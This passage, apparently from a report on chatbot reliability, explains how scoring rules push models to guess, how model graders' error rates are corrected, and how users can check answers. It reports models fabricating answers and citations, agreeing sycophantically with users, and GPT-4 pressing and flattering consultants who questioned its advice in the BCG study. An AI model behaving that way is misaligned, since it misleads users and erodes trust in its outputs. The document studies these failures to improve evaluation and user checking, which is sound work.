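A penalty of only 0.05 points per wrong answer puts gpt-5-thinking-mini ahead of o4-mini. With a penalty of 3 points, gpt-5-thinking-mini also outscores the larger gpt-5-thinking, which answers far more questions correctly, and a program that refuses every question outscores all three models. Because the choice of penalty can decide the ranking, the three separate counts are more informative than any single score.

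Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, May 2026) that accuracy-only scoring is one reason chatbots make things up. Under such scoring, a guess with any chance of being right earns more points on average than abstaining, which earns none. OpenAI released the core of this argument as a preprint in 2025. Of ten popular tests that the preprint examines, nine give no credit for abstaining, and the tenth gives only partial credit.

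The proposed cure is to tell the model, as part of each question, to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, and to deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. A guess then earns on average

*c* − (1 − *c*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is above zero only if *c* is greater than *t*. For a threshold of 50% the penalty is 1 point, for 75% it is 3 (the preprint prints 2, but its formula gives 3) and for 90% it is 9. Stating the threshold matters because otherwise the model can't know how cautious to be. The scores in the table above are unfair in this respect, since nobody had told those models about a penalty.

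Kalai and colleagues want this scoring in the main tests that developers compete on, because another specialised hallucination test would have little effect while hundreds of other tests reward guessing. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) accepts the argument and extends it to training, where reward models that favour long, confident answers also push chatbots to guess. The argument could also explain why the models Fan and colleagues tested guessed more often about obscure subjects than about invented ones, since only a guess about something real can be right.

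There are reasons to doubt how much the change would achieve. To follow an instruction to answer only when it is 75% sure, a model must be able to tell how sure it is, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* reports that models systematically overestimate their chance of being right. The preprint itself notes that training after the first stage can make a model's confidence less accurate. The SimpleQA comparison also suggests that scoreboards are not the only influence. OpenAI released a model that abstained on half the questions while most scoreboards still gave no credit for abstaining, so developers can evidently teach abstention when they want to. This doesn't refute the argument about incentives, but it means they aren't decisive.

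Everyday answers are also hard to grade because a chatbot can abstain on one claim and answer the rest. A reply is good if it gets seven points right and tells the buyer to look up the deadline on the consumer office's website. A grader should mark the deadline as unanswered, and the rubric should set a penalty for the omission. Without one, a chatbot could keep its error rate low by referring every user to a lawyer.

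### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

Niwa and colleagues paid about $7.50 per claim for careful checking. At that price, a test of 1,825 answers with eight claims each would cost about $110,000. A cheaper plan is to use a model to grade everything, have people carefully check a random sample, and then use that sample to correct the model's total.

The correction needs the grader's sensitivity, or detection rate, and its specificity, the share of correct answers that it accepts. Specificity is 1 minus the false alarm rate. If *p* is the true answer error rate, the grader flags a share *p* × sensitivity because they contain errors, and a share (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity) by mistake. Together these make up the observed rate:

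observed = *p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity).

Solving for *p* gives

*p* = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for model graders, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the same derivation. The formula works for claims as well as whole answers, if all the figures use the same unit.

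Suppose a grader flags 10% of answers, with a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 98%. The true error rate is then (0.10 + 0.98 − 1)/(0.60 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.08/0.58, or about 13.8%. Out of 1,000 answers, 138 contain errors. The grader catches 83 of them and wrongly flags 17 of the 862 good ones, for a total of 100 flagged answers, or 10%.

The result depends heavily on the false alarm rate. If the specificity is really 95%, the same 10% corresponds to a true rate of 9.1%, so the grader has reported too many errors instead of too few. At 90% specificity, false alarms could account for everything it flagged. Correct answers usually outnumber faulty ones, so even a low false alarm rate can produce many false alarms.

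This matters most when errors are rare. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the formula to estimate how often reviewers of scientific papers made similar comments. Its model grader had correctly rejected 91 of 94 dissimilar pairs, a specificity of 96.8%, so the formula gave a negative answer whenever the observed rate fell below 3.2%. The researchers set those answers to zero. The formula would also give a negative answer for GPT-5.2 Thinking's published rate of 0.8% of claims wrong if the grader wrongly flagged even 1% of true claims.

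The false alarm rate is also uncertain, since three mistakes in 94 are compatible with a rate anywhere from about 1% to 9%. Sensitivity is just as hard to estimate, because it depends only on the answers with errors, and the sample contains few of them. In the example with a 13.8% error rate, 360 randomly chosen answers would include only about 50 with errors. If the measured sensitivity were 60%, the true value could be anywhere from 46% to 74%. That uncertainty alone would put the corrected error rate between 11% and 18%.

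The carefully checked sample must include answers that the grader accepted, because the errors it missed are among them. The sample must also come from the chatbot being evaluated. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against using one chatbot's sample to correct another's results, especially if the grader is weak. Suppose a grader flags 10% of the answers from each of two chatbots and accepts 98% of each chatbot's correct answers. It catches 60% of the first chatbot's errors but only 40% of the second's, which are subtler. The true error rates are then 13.8% and 21%, but researchers who assumed that the grader caught 60% of errors for both would report the same rate for each.

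Another way to test a grader is to plant errors in answers and see whether it finds them. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) took 100 questions from Google users, made several versions of each answer with increasing amounts of false information, and checked whether the graders' scores fell as the false information increased. Planting errors takes little effort, and the tester knows where they are. But planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than a chatbot's own, so how well a grader detects them is only a rough guide to how well it detects the chatbot's.

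The people who check the sample can miss errors too, which can make a good grader look very inaccurate. In the medical study by Cecil and Freedman, there were only six sections that all the first readers agreed contained an error. If the researchers had used only those sections as the answer key, 2% of the sections GPT-5 flagged would have counted as real errors, compared with 90% under the experts' later verdicts. GPT-5 caught 71% of the faulty sections according to the experts and 80% according to the fact-checkers, while a single first reader caught about 20%. These figures somewhat overstate GPT-5's performance, because its flags helped determine which sections the experts reviewed. New runs of GPT-5, and of a Gemini model that had played no part in the selection, did less well but still caught far more than a single reader.

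### Estimating the errors that nobody found

If every checker misses errors, the corrected rate still leaves some out. Two checkers who work separately can estimate how many from the overlap between the errors they find. Biologists use the same method to count fish. They mark and release one catch, then see how many fish in a second catch have marks.

Suppose one checker finds 30 errors in a set of answers and another finds 24, of which 12 are the same. The second checker has found 12 of the first one's 30, or 40%. If she finds 40% of all errors, her 24 must be 40% of 60. The general formula is

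total = (found by the first × found by the second) / found by both = 30 × 24 / 12 = 60.

Together the checkers have found 30 + 24 − 12 = 42 different errors, so about 18 remain. Because the numbers are small, the 95% confidence interval for the total is wide, running from about 42 to 75. The checkers may have missed almost no errors or more than 30.

The method assumes that an error found by one checker is no more likely than any other to be found by the second. In practice, both tend to notice the same obvious errors. Suppose there are 100 errors, 50 easy and 50 hard, and each checker finds 70% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. Each finds 40 on average. About 25 of these are found by both, nearly all of them easy, so the formula estimates a total of 40 × 40 / 25 = 64. Together the checkers have found 55 different errors, so they conclude that 9 are missing, when the real number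 is 45.

The two checkers found many of the same errors, which made them look more thorough than they were. The estimate also leaves out errors that neither could notice, such as the omission of a rule neither has heard of. The estimated number of errors is therefore usually best treated as a minimum.

Choosing different kinds of checker helps. Two copies of the same model will miss many of the same errors, while a consumer lawyer and a model with web access will miss fewer of the same ones. Checkers can also differ too much. If one looks only at prices and the other only at deadlines, they will find few of the same errors and the estimate of total errors will be too high. False alarms also raise the estimate, because two people rarely make the same one. If 6 of the first checker's 30 errors are false alarms that the second checker did not flag, removing them lowers the estimate from 60 to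 48. The checkers should therefore confirm each suspected error before they use the formula.

### A grading protocol

Cecil and Freedman's design comes closest to dealing with all these problems. With a few changes, it would work for everyday questions as follows.

1. At least two people and one model check each answer independently. The model should come from a different company than the chatbot. Each checker has the user's country, product and date, marks every claim, and separately notes anything important that is missing. Nobody sees the others' marks, because the estimate of undetected errors depends on their working apart.

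2. The researchers pool every suspicion, including those that only one checker raised. A majority vote would throw away most of the errors that are hard to see. Pooling is an old practice in tests of search engines, where assessors review everything that any of the competing systems found. The researchers then add a random sample of claims that nobody questioned. Without it, they can't measure how often all the checkers missed something.

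3. An adjudicator who knows the subject judges each claim without knowing who questioned it, or whether anyone did. She has to find evidence that was valid on the date of the question and record the passage. Only after writing down a verdict does she read the checkers' comments, and the researchers keep both her first and her final verdict in case a persuasive but mistaken comment changes her mind.

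4. The adjudicator labels each confirmed error or omission as major or minor by what would happen to a person who followed the answer, and notes whether it concerns the main point of the question. The researchers need to define these labels before the grading starts, or they could move the line between major and minor once they have seen the results.

5. The researchers publish the individual verdicts along with the error rate, and a second adjudicator repeats part of the work. Even careful adjudicators often disagree. Where Cecil and Freedman had two experts judge the same section, they agreed 81% of the time, and pairs of fact-checkers agreed 67% of the time. If a chatbot's answer error rate is 4% when only undisputed errors count and 7% when disputed ones count too, readers need both figures.

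## What can a single user do to check an answer?

Without a panel of checkers or an adjudicator, a buyer with a broken washing machine can still check a chatbot's answer by asking again, trying another chatbot, opening the sources, asking how sure the chatbot is, arguing with it, or testing it on a subject she knows. Researchers have tested most of these checks, though usually on exam questions, trivia or law rather than questions about refunds.

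### Asking the same question again

*Statistically Supported LLM Ingredient and Recipe Data Collection in Computational Nutrition* (2026) explains that a chatbot's repeated answers tend to cluster when the training data support them well, while guesses scatter. If a buyer asks about a refund deadline in three new chats and gets 60, 30 and 14 days, at least two of the answers are wrong and she knows to look the deadline up. She should start a new chat each time because within one chat the model's input includes its earlier answer.

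Asking the same question again doesn't average out a mistake that the model learned in training, because every answer comes from the same model. Suppose the chatbot gives a wrong deadline of 60 days in 90% of chats. The chance that three more chats all repeat it is 0.9³, or 73%. If it gives 60 days in half of chats, the chance falls to 12.5%.

*Unstable Intelligence* (Cicek, Ulu and colleagues, 2025), a study led from Washington State University, compared ChatGPT's true-or-false answers on 719 hypotheses from business journals with the published findings. The researchers gave each prompt ten times, using GPT-3.5 in mid-2024 and GPT-5 mini in mid-2025. Overall accuracy rose from 76.5% to 80%.

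| Ten answers to the same prompt | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All right | 66.3% | 72.9% |
| Some right, some wrong | 19.8% | 13.2% |
| All wrong | 13.9% | 13.9% |

A user can ask a chatbot the same question several times and treat mixed answers as a warning. ChatGPT was asked about each hypothesis ten times, and in Washington State University's press release, *AI gets a D*, Cicek says that several hypotheses got five "true" answers and five "false" ones. In 2025, answers to the hypotheses with mixed results were right only about 54% of the time. But ten identical answers were weak reassurance, because they were wrong for 16% of the hypotheses that got them, while 20% of all answers were wrong. About 70% of the wrong answers concerned hypotheses that ChatGPT got wrong all ten times, so repeating the question ten times would not have exposed them.

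Many of these stable errors probably come from a tendency to agree with the user. When the research had not supported a hypothesis, GPT-5 mini was right only 16.4% of the time. It is therefore safer for the buyer to ask "What is the refund deadline?" than "Is the refund deadline 60 days?" Everyday facts may produce fewer stable errors than business hypotheses, where the right answer can depend on how one particular study turned out.

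Newer models still repeat some of their errors when asked the same question again. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, asked DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 the same trivia questions. On the 99 questions they kept, DeepSeek made nine errors and Sonnet eight. When they asked each question three more times, DeepSeek repeated four of its nine errors all three times, and Sonnet repeated two of its eight. With only 17 errors in total, the true share of errors repeated all three times could be anywhere from about 14% to 62%.

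On harder questions, a chatbot's most common answer can often be wrong. In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) analysed sets of 50 answers that GPT-4.1 gave to difficult multiple-choice science questions. The most common answer in a set was wrong 42% to 60% of the time. They then ran a simulation in which one wrong answer to each question was the most likely and every answer was drawn independently. This reproduced 81% to 93% of the agreement they measured in the sets with a wrong majority. Repeated answers can therefore agree strongly just because the model tends to give the same wrong answer.

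Asking the same question again can occasionally reveal an omission too. If only one of three replies includes a requirement to reject the machine in writing, the buyer still learns of a rule to look up.

### Asking a second chatbot

Asking a second chatbot can expose a mistake, but the second often makes the same one. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice exam questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices among the three wrong options. In a larger collection of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. More accurate models shared more of their wrong answers, even when different companies had built them.

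Studies from 2026 suggest that models still tend to make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models without internet access on 305 multiple-choice questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3%, below the 90.5% of the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro.

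Checking an answer with another company's chatbot helps less than one might expect, because the two may make similar errors. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that the errors of a Google model and an Alibaba model were more alike than those of two Alibaba models of different sizes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), models judged which of two answers was better. The errors of leading models from different companies were about as correlated (0.42) as those of two of Google's Gemini models (0.40). The correlation was only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of open-weight models, which anyone can download. However, the open-weight models were less accurate on that test, so a user who picks one for its independence may get a worse second opinion.

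Models can also share serious errors. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) tested groups of three models on clinical questions and found that all three agreed on many of the high-risk errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Forecasting differs from looking up a deadline, though, because a surprising event can make every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

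Asking a second chatbot can still help. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) argues that agreement between independently trained models can be a good way to select answers to reasoning problems if their errors differ enough. But comparing answers doesn't reveal an error when both chatbots give the same wrong answer. In an invented example, two chatbots each get 10% of deadline questions wrong, and when both are wrong, they give the same wrong deadline 60% of the time.

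| | Errors independent | Second chatbot wrong on half of the first one's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both wrong | 1% of questions | 5% of questions |
| They give the same answer | 81.6% | 88% |
| Chance that a shared answer is wrong | 0.7% | 3.4% |
| Chance that the first is wrong when they disagree | 51% | 58% |

When the chatbots share some errors, their agreement lowers the chance of a wrong deadline from 10% to 3.4%. That is useful, but the remaining chance is about five times as high as it would be if the errors were independent. The buyer learns much more when the chatbots disagree. She should give the second chatbot her original question without the first chatbot's answer, which might influence it. If both search the web, she should also check their sources, because two answers based on the same outdated page are no more reliable than one.

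### Opening the sources

Users still have to open the links in an answer, because a link makes a claim look checked even if nobody has checked it. Manrique and colleagues examined the laws and rulings that models without web search cited in written answers. About half were correct, and the rest were the wrong law or ruling or didn't exist. Manrique and colleagues also cite an American study of commercial legal research tools, which gave incorrect answers 17% to 33% of the time even though they retrieve documents before answering.

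Web search makes invented references less common, but the cited page may not support the claim. This was the main fault in Claude Opus 4.5's citations on HalluHard's research questions, so a user who checks only that the link works would miss most of the problems.

Searching for a quotation's exact words in the original source would expose most invented or misattributed quotations. Even people who write about AI can miss them. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* reported in May 2026 that the *New York Times* had found several such quotations in a book about how AI reshapes truth.

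The washing machine's buyer should open the page and find the sentence with the deadline. Then she should check who published the page, which country it covers and when the rule applied, because a page from the neighbouring country would seem to confirm the 60 days.

She should also read the paragraphs around that sentence, because that is her best chance of finding something the chatbot left out. For example, an official page about rejecting faulty goods will probably say that the buyer has to do it in writing. But a page that repeats the chatbot's error will seem to confirm it, and a page about the general rule may not mention an exception that applies to her. A shop's page is first-hand evidence of its prices and returns address, but it is less reliable on rights that the shop would rather not advertise.

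### Asking how sure it is

Steyvers and colleagues found that a model has some information about its uncertainty that its answers don't convey to the reader. A user can get some of it by asking for a confidence percentage. Meyer and colleagues had DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 state their confidence along with each trivia answer. When a right answer and a wrong answer were picked at random, the right one had the higher confidence 96% of the time for DeepSeek and 94% for Sonnet, counting ties as half. Asking each question three more times and measuring how well the answers agreed separated right from wrong less well, at 77% and 79%.

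A chatbot's stated confidence is more useful for ranking its answers than as an exact percentage. When Meyer and colleagues reworded their question about the same answers without changing its meaning, 4% to 9% of the answers moved across an 80% confidence threshold. When they asked DeepSeek in a separate step how likely its answers were to be right, its average confidence was 78%, although 91% were right.

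Confidence also separated right from wrong less clearly in longer answers. DeepSeek wrote 100 claims about 20 people and gave its confidence in each claim. Wikipedia supported 83 and contradicted five. The average confidence was 92% for the supported claims and 83% for the contradicted ones. Accepting only claims with a confidence of at least 90% would still have let through one of the five contradicted claims, though five is too few for a reliable rate.

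A user can ask for a confidence rating on each claim and look up the lowest-rated ones. Important claims are worth checking even if they are rated highly. For example, if a refund deadline changed after the model was trained, the model may still rate the old deadline at 98% because it learned it from hundreds of pages. The ratings also don't cover anything the answer left out.

### Challenging the answer

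Many users check an answer by replying "Are you sure?" or saying that they think it is wrong. This check is unreliable because chatbots can change a right answer or keep a wrong one.

The evidence on chatbots defending their answers comes from *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, a study by Steven Randazzo, Kate Kellogg and colleagues. According to Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, 72 consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG) used GPT-4 to choose which of a fictitious company's clothing brands to invest in. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts and classified the model's replies when the consultants tried to check its advice.

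At first GPT-4 restated its recommendation with more statistics and detail. If the consultants persisted, it apologised, flattered them and promised to be transparent, but kept its conclusion. With further questions, it used a wider mix of claims to credibility, logical arguments and appeals to partnership. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* adds that so much data they hadn't asked for could overwhelm consultants and lead them to override their own judgement.

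Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, gives the number of consultants as 244, perhaps counting everyone in the experiment instead of only those who tried to check the answers. More importantly, the education writer Stephen Downes objects that the model dates from 2023 and doubts that the task had a correct answer. If it had none, a model that defended its choice wasn't necessarily defending an error. BCG says the business problem did have a right answer, in its account of a 2023 experiment with GPT-4 that probably included the same task. The model's age is still a limitation, since later chatbots may respond to challenges quite differently.

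Some later versions have been too agreeable, like the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025. Axios describes the familiar case of a chatbot telling the user they are exactly right and then making another error. If the buyer says "I thought it was 30 days", the chatbot may agree because 30 is correct or because she suggested it, and it might also have agreed if she had said 90.

Walsh recommends checking facts outside the chat. Within the chat, asking for specific information is more useful than expressing doubt. The buyer could ask which country's law the chatbot used, when the rule took effect and what a customer must do for a rejection to count. The answers may also be wrong, but they give her something to look up and may include the rule about writing.

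### Trying it on a familiar subject

Users can catch more of a chatbot's errors when they ask about a subject they know well, but finding none there is weak evidence of its error rate on other subjects.

Accuracy can vary even between related subjects. In the Colombian test, the 15 models averaged 81% on labour law and 80% on tax law, but 71% on both administrative law and court procedure. A tax lawyer who tried a chatbot only on tax questions would have overestimated how reliable its advice was on filing a court case. Accuracy could differ more between law and recipes, or between one country's rules and another's.

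Chatbots' rankings carry over better than their absolute scores. The models' ranking stayed much the same from one area of law to another. The ranking on multiple-choice questions also closely matched the one on written answers, with a rank correlation of 0.94, where 1 would mean the same order. But the scores themselves were very different. GPT-5.4 got 85.9% of the multiple-choice questions right, while its written answers scored 0.45 out of 1 for agreement with experts' reference answers, the highest written score of any model. An answer can lose points for leaving things out, so this score doesn't mean that 55% of the answers were wrong.

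A chatbot can also do well at one kind of task and less well at another. BCG found that GPT-4 was better at producing ideas than at weighing figures and interviews to solve a business problem. Its research arm, the BCG Henderson Institute, warned that it isn't obvious which tasks suit the tool.

The best trial questions are therefore close to the real one. Before asking about this year's tax return, a taxpayer can ask about a complication from last year that the tax office has already settled. A buyer who once returned a faulty kettle can ask about that case. Even if the chatbot answers the old question correctly, it may still be wrong about a rule that changed last month, but a wrong answer is a good reason to distrust it on the new question.

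### Which claims deserve the effort

Nobody can run all these checks on every sentence, and Axios notes that double-checking can use up the hours a chatbot saves. A user can compare the cost of a check with the loss it is likely to prevent:

expected benefit = *p* × *c* × *L*,

where *p* is the chance that the claim is false, *c* is the chance that the check would reveal it, and *L* is what the user would lose by relying on the false claim.

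Suppose the washing machine cost £600 and the delivery £20. If each claim has a 5% chance of being false and a check would reveal 90% of errors, looking up the refund deadline is worth 0.05 × 0.9 × £600, or £27, while looking up whether the refund includes delivery is worth 90p. The user can't estimate the chance that a claim is false well, for the same reasons that errors are hard to notice. But the user usually has a fair idea of the possible loss, which often varies far more from claim to claim than the chance of an error does.

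A practical rule is to check claims against an official or first-hand source when an error would be seriously harmful, irreversible or slow to show. Such sources include the tax office's page for the right year, a medicine's package leaflet or a pharmacist, and the manual for the exact model of an appliance. Users don't need to check claims when an error would be harmless and show at once, such as a reference to a phone menu that isn't there.

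Applied to the washing-machine answer, the rule leaves only a few minutes' work:

| Claim in the answer | If it is false | What the buyer should do |
|---|---|---|
| The refund deadline is 60 days | She may lose the £600 refund for good, and learn of it too late | Check now with the consumer office or in the law itself |
| She can still ask for a repair or replacement later | She may wait and find she has no remedy left | Check now, on the same page |
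| The shop is responsible, and must disprove a fault in the first six months | The shop may refuse, and the argument uses up time | Read the same page before replying to a refusal |
| The shop pays for collection | She may have to pay for a van | Ask the shop to confirm by email before booking one |
| The order confirmation is enough proof | The shop will ask for something else | Send it and see |
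| The refund includes delivery and arrives within 14 days | She gets £20 less or waits a little longer | Look it up only if that happens |

The chatbot never mentioned the rule about writing, so it isn't in the table. The buyer has to read the official page to find out what she must do, as well as to check the number of days.

She can also act in a way that works whether or not the answer is right. If she emails the shop on day 12 to reject the machine, she meets both the 30-day and the 60-day deadline and has her rejection in writing. Filing a tax return early similarly protects against a wrong deadline.

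A chatbot's "no" needs checking even when it seems harmless. The tenant who missed out on her rent rebate could have looked up the income limit on the housing office's website, or applied and let the office decide.
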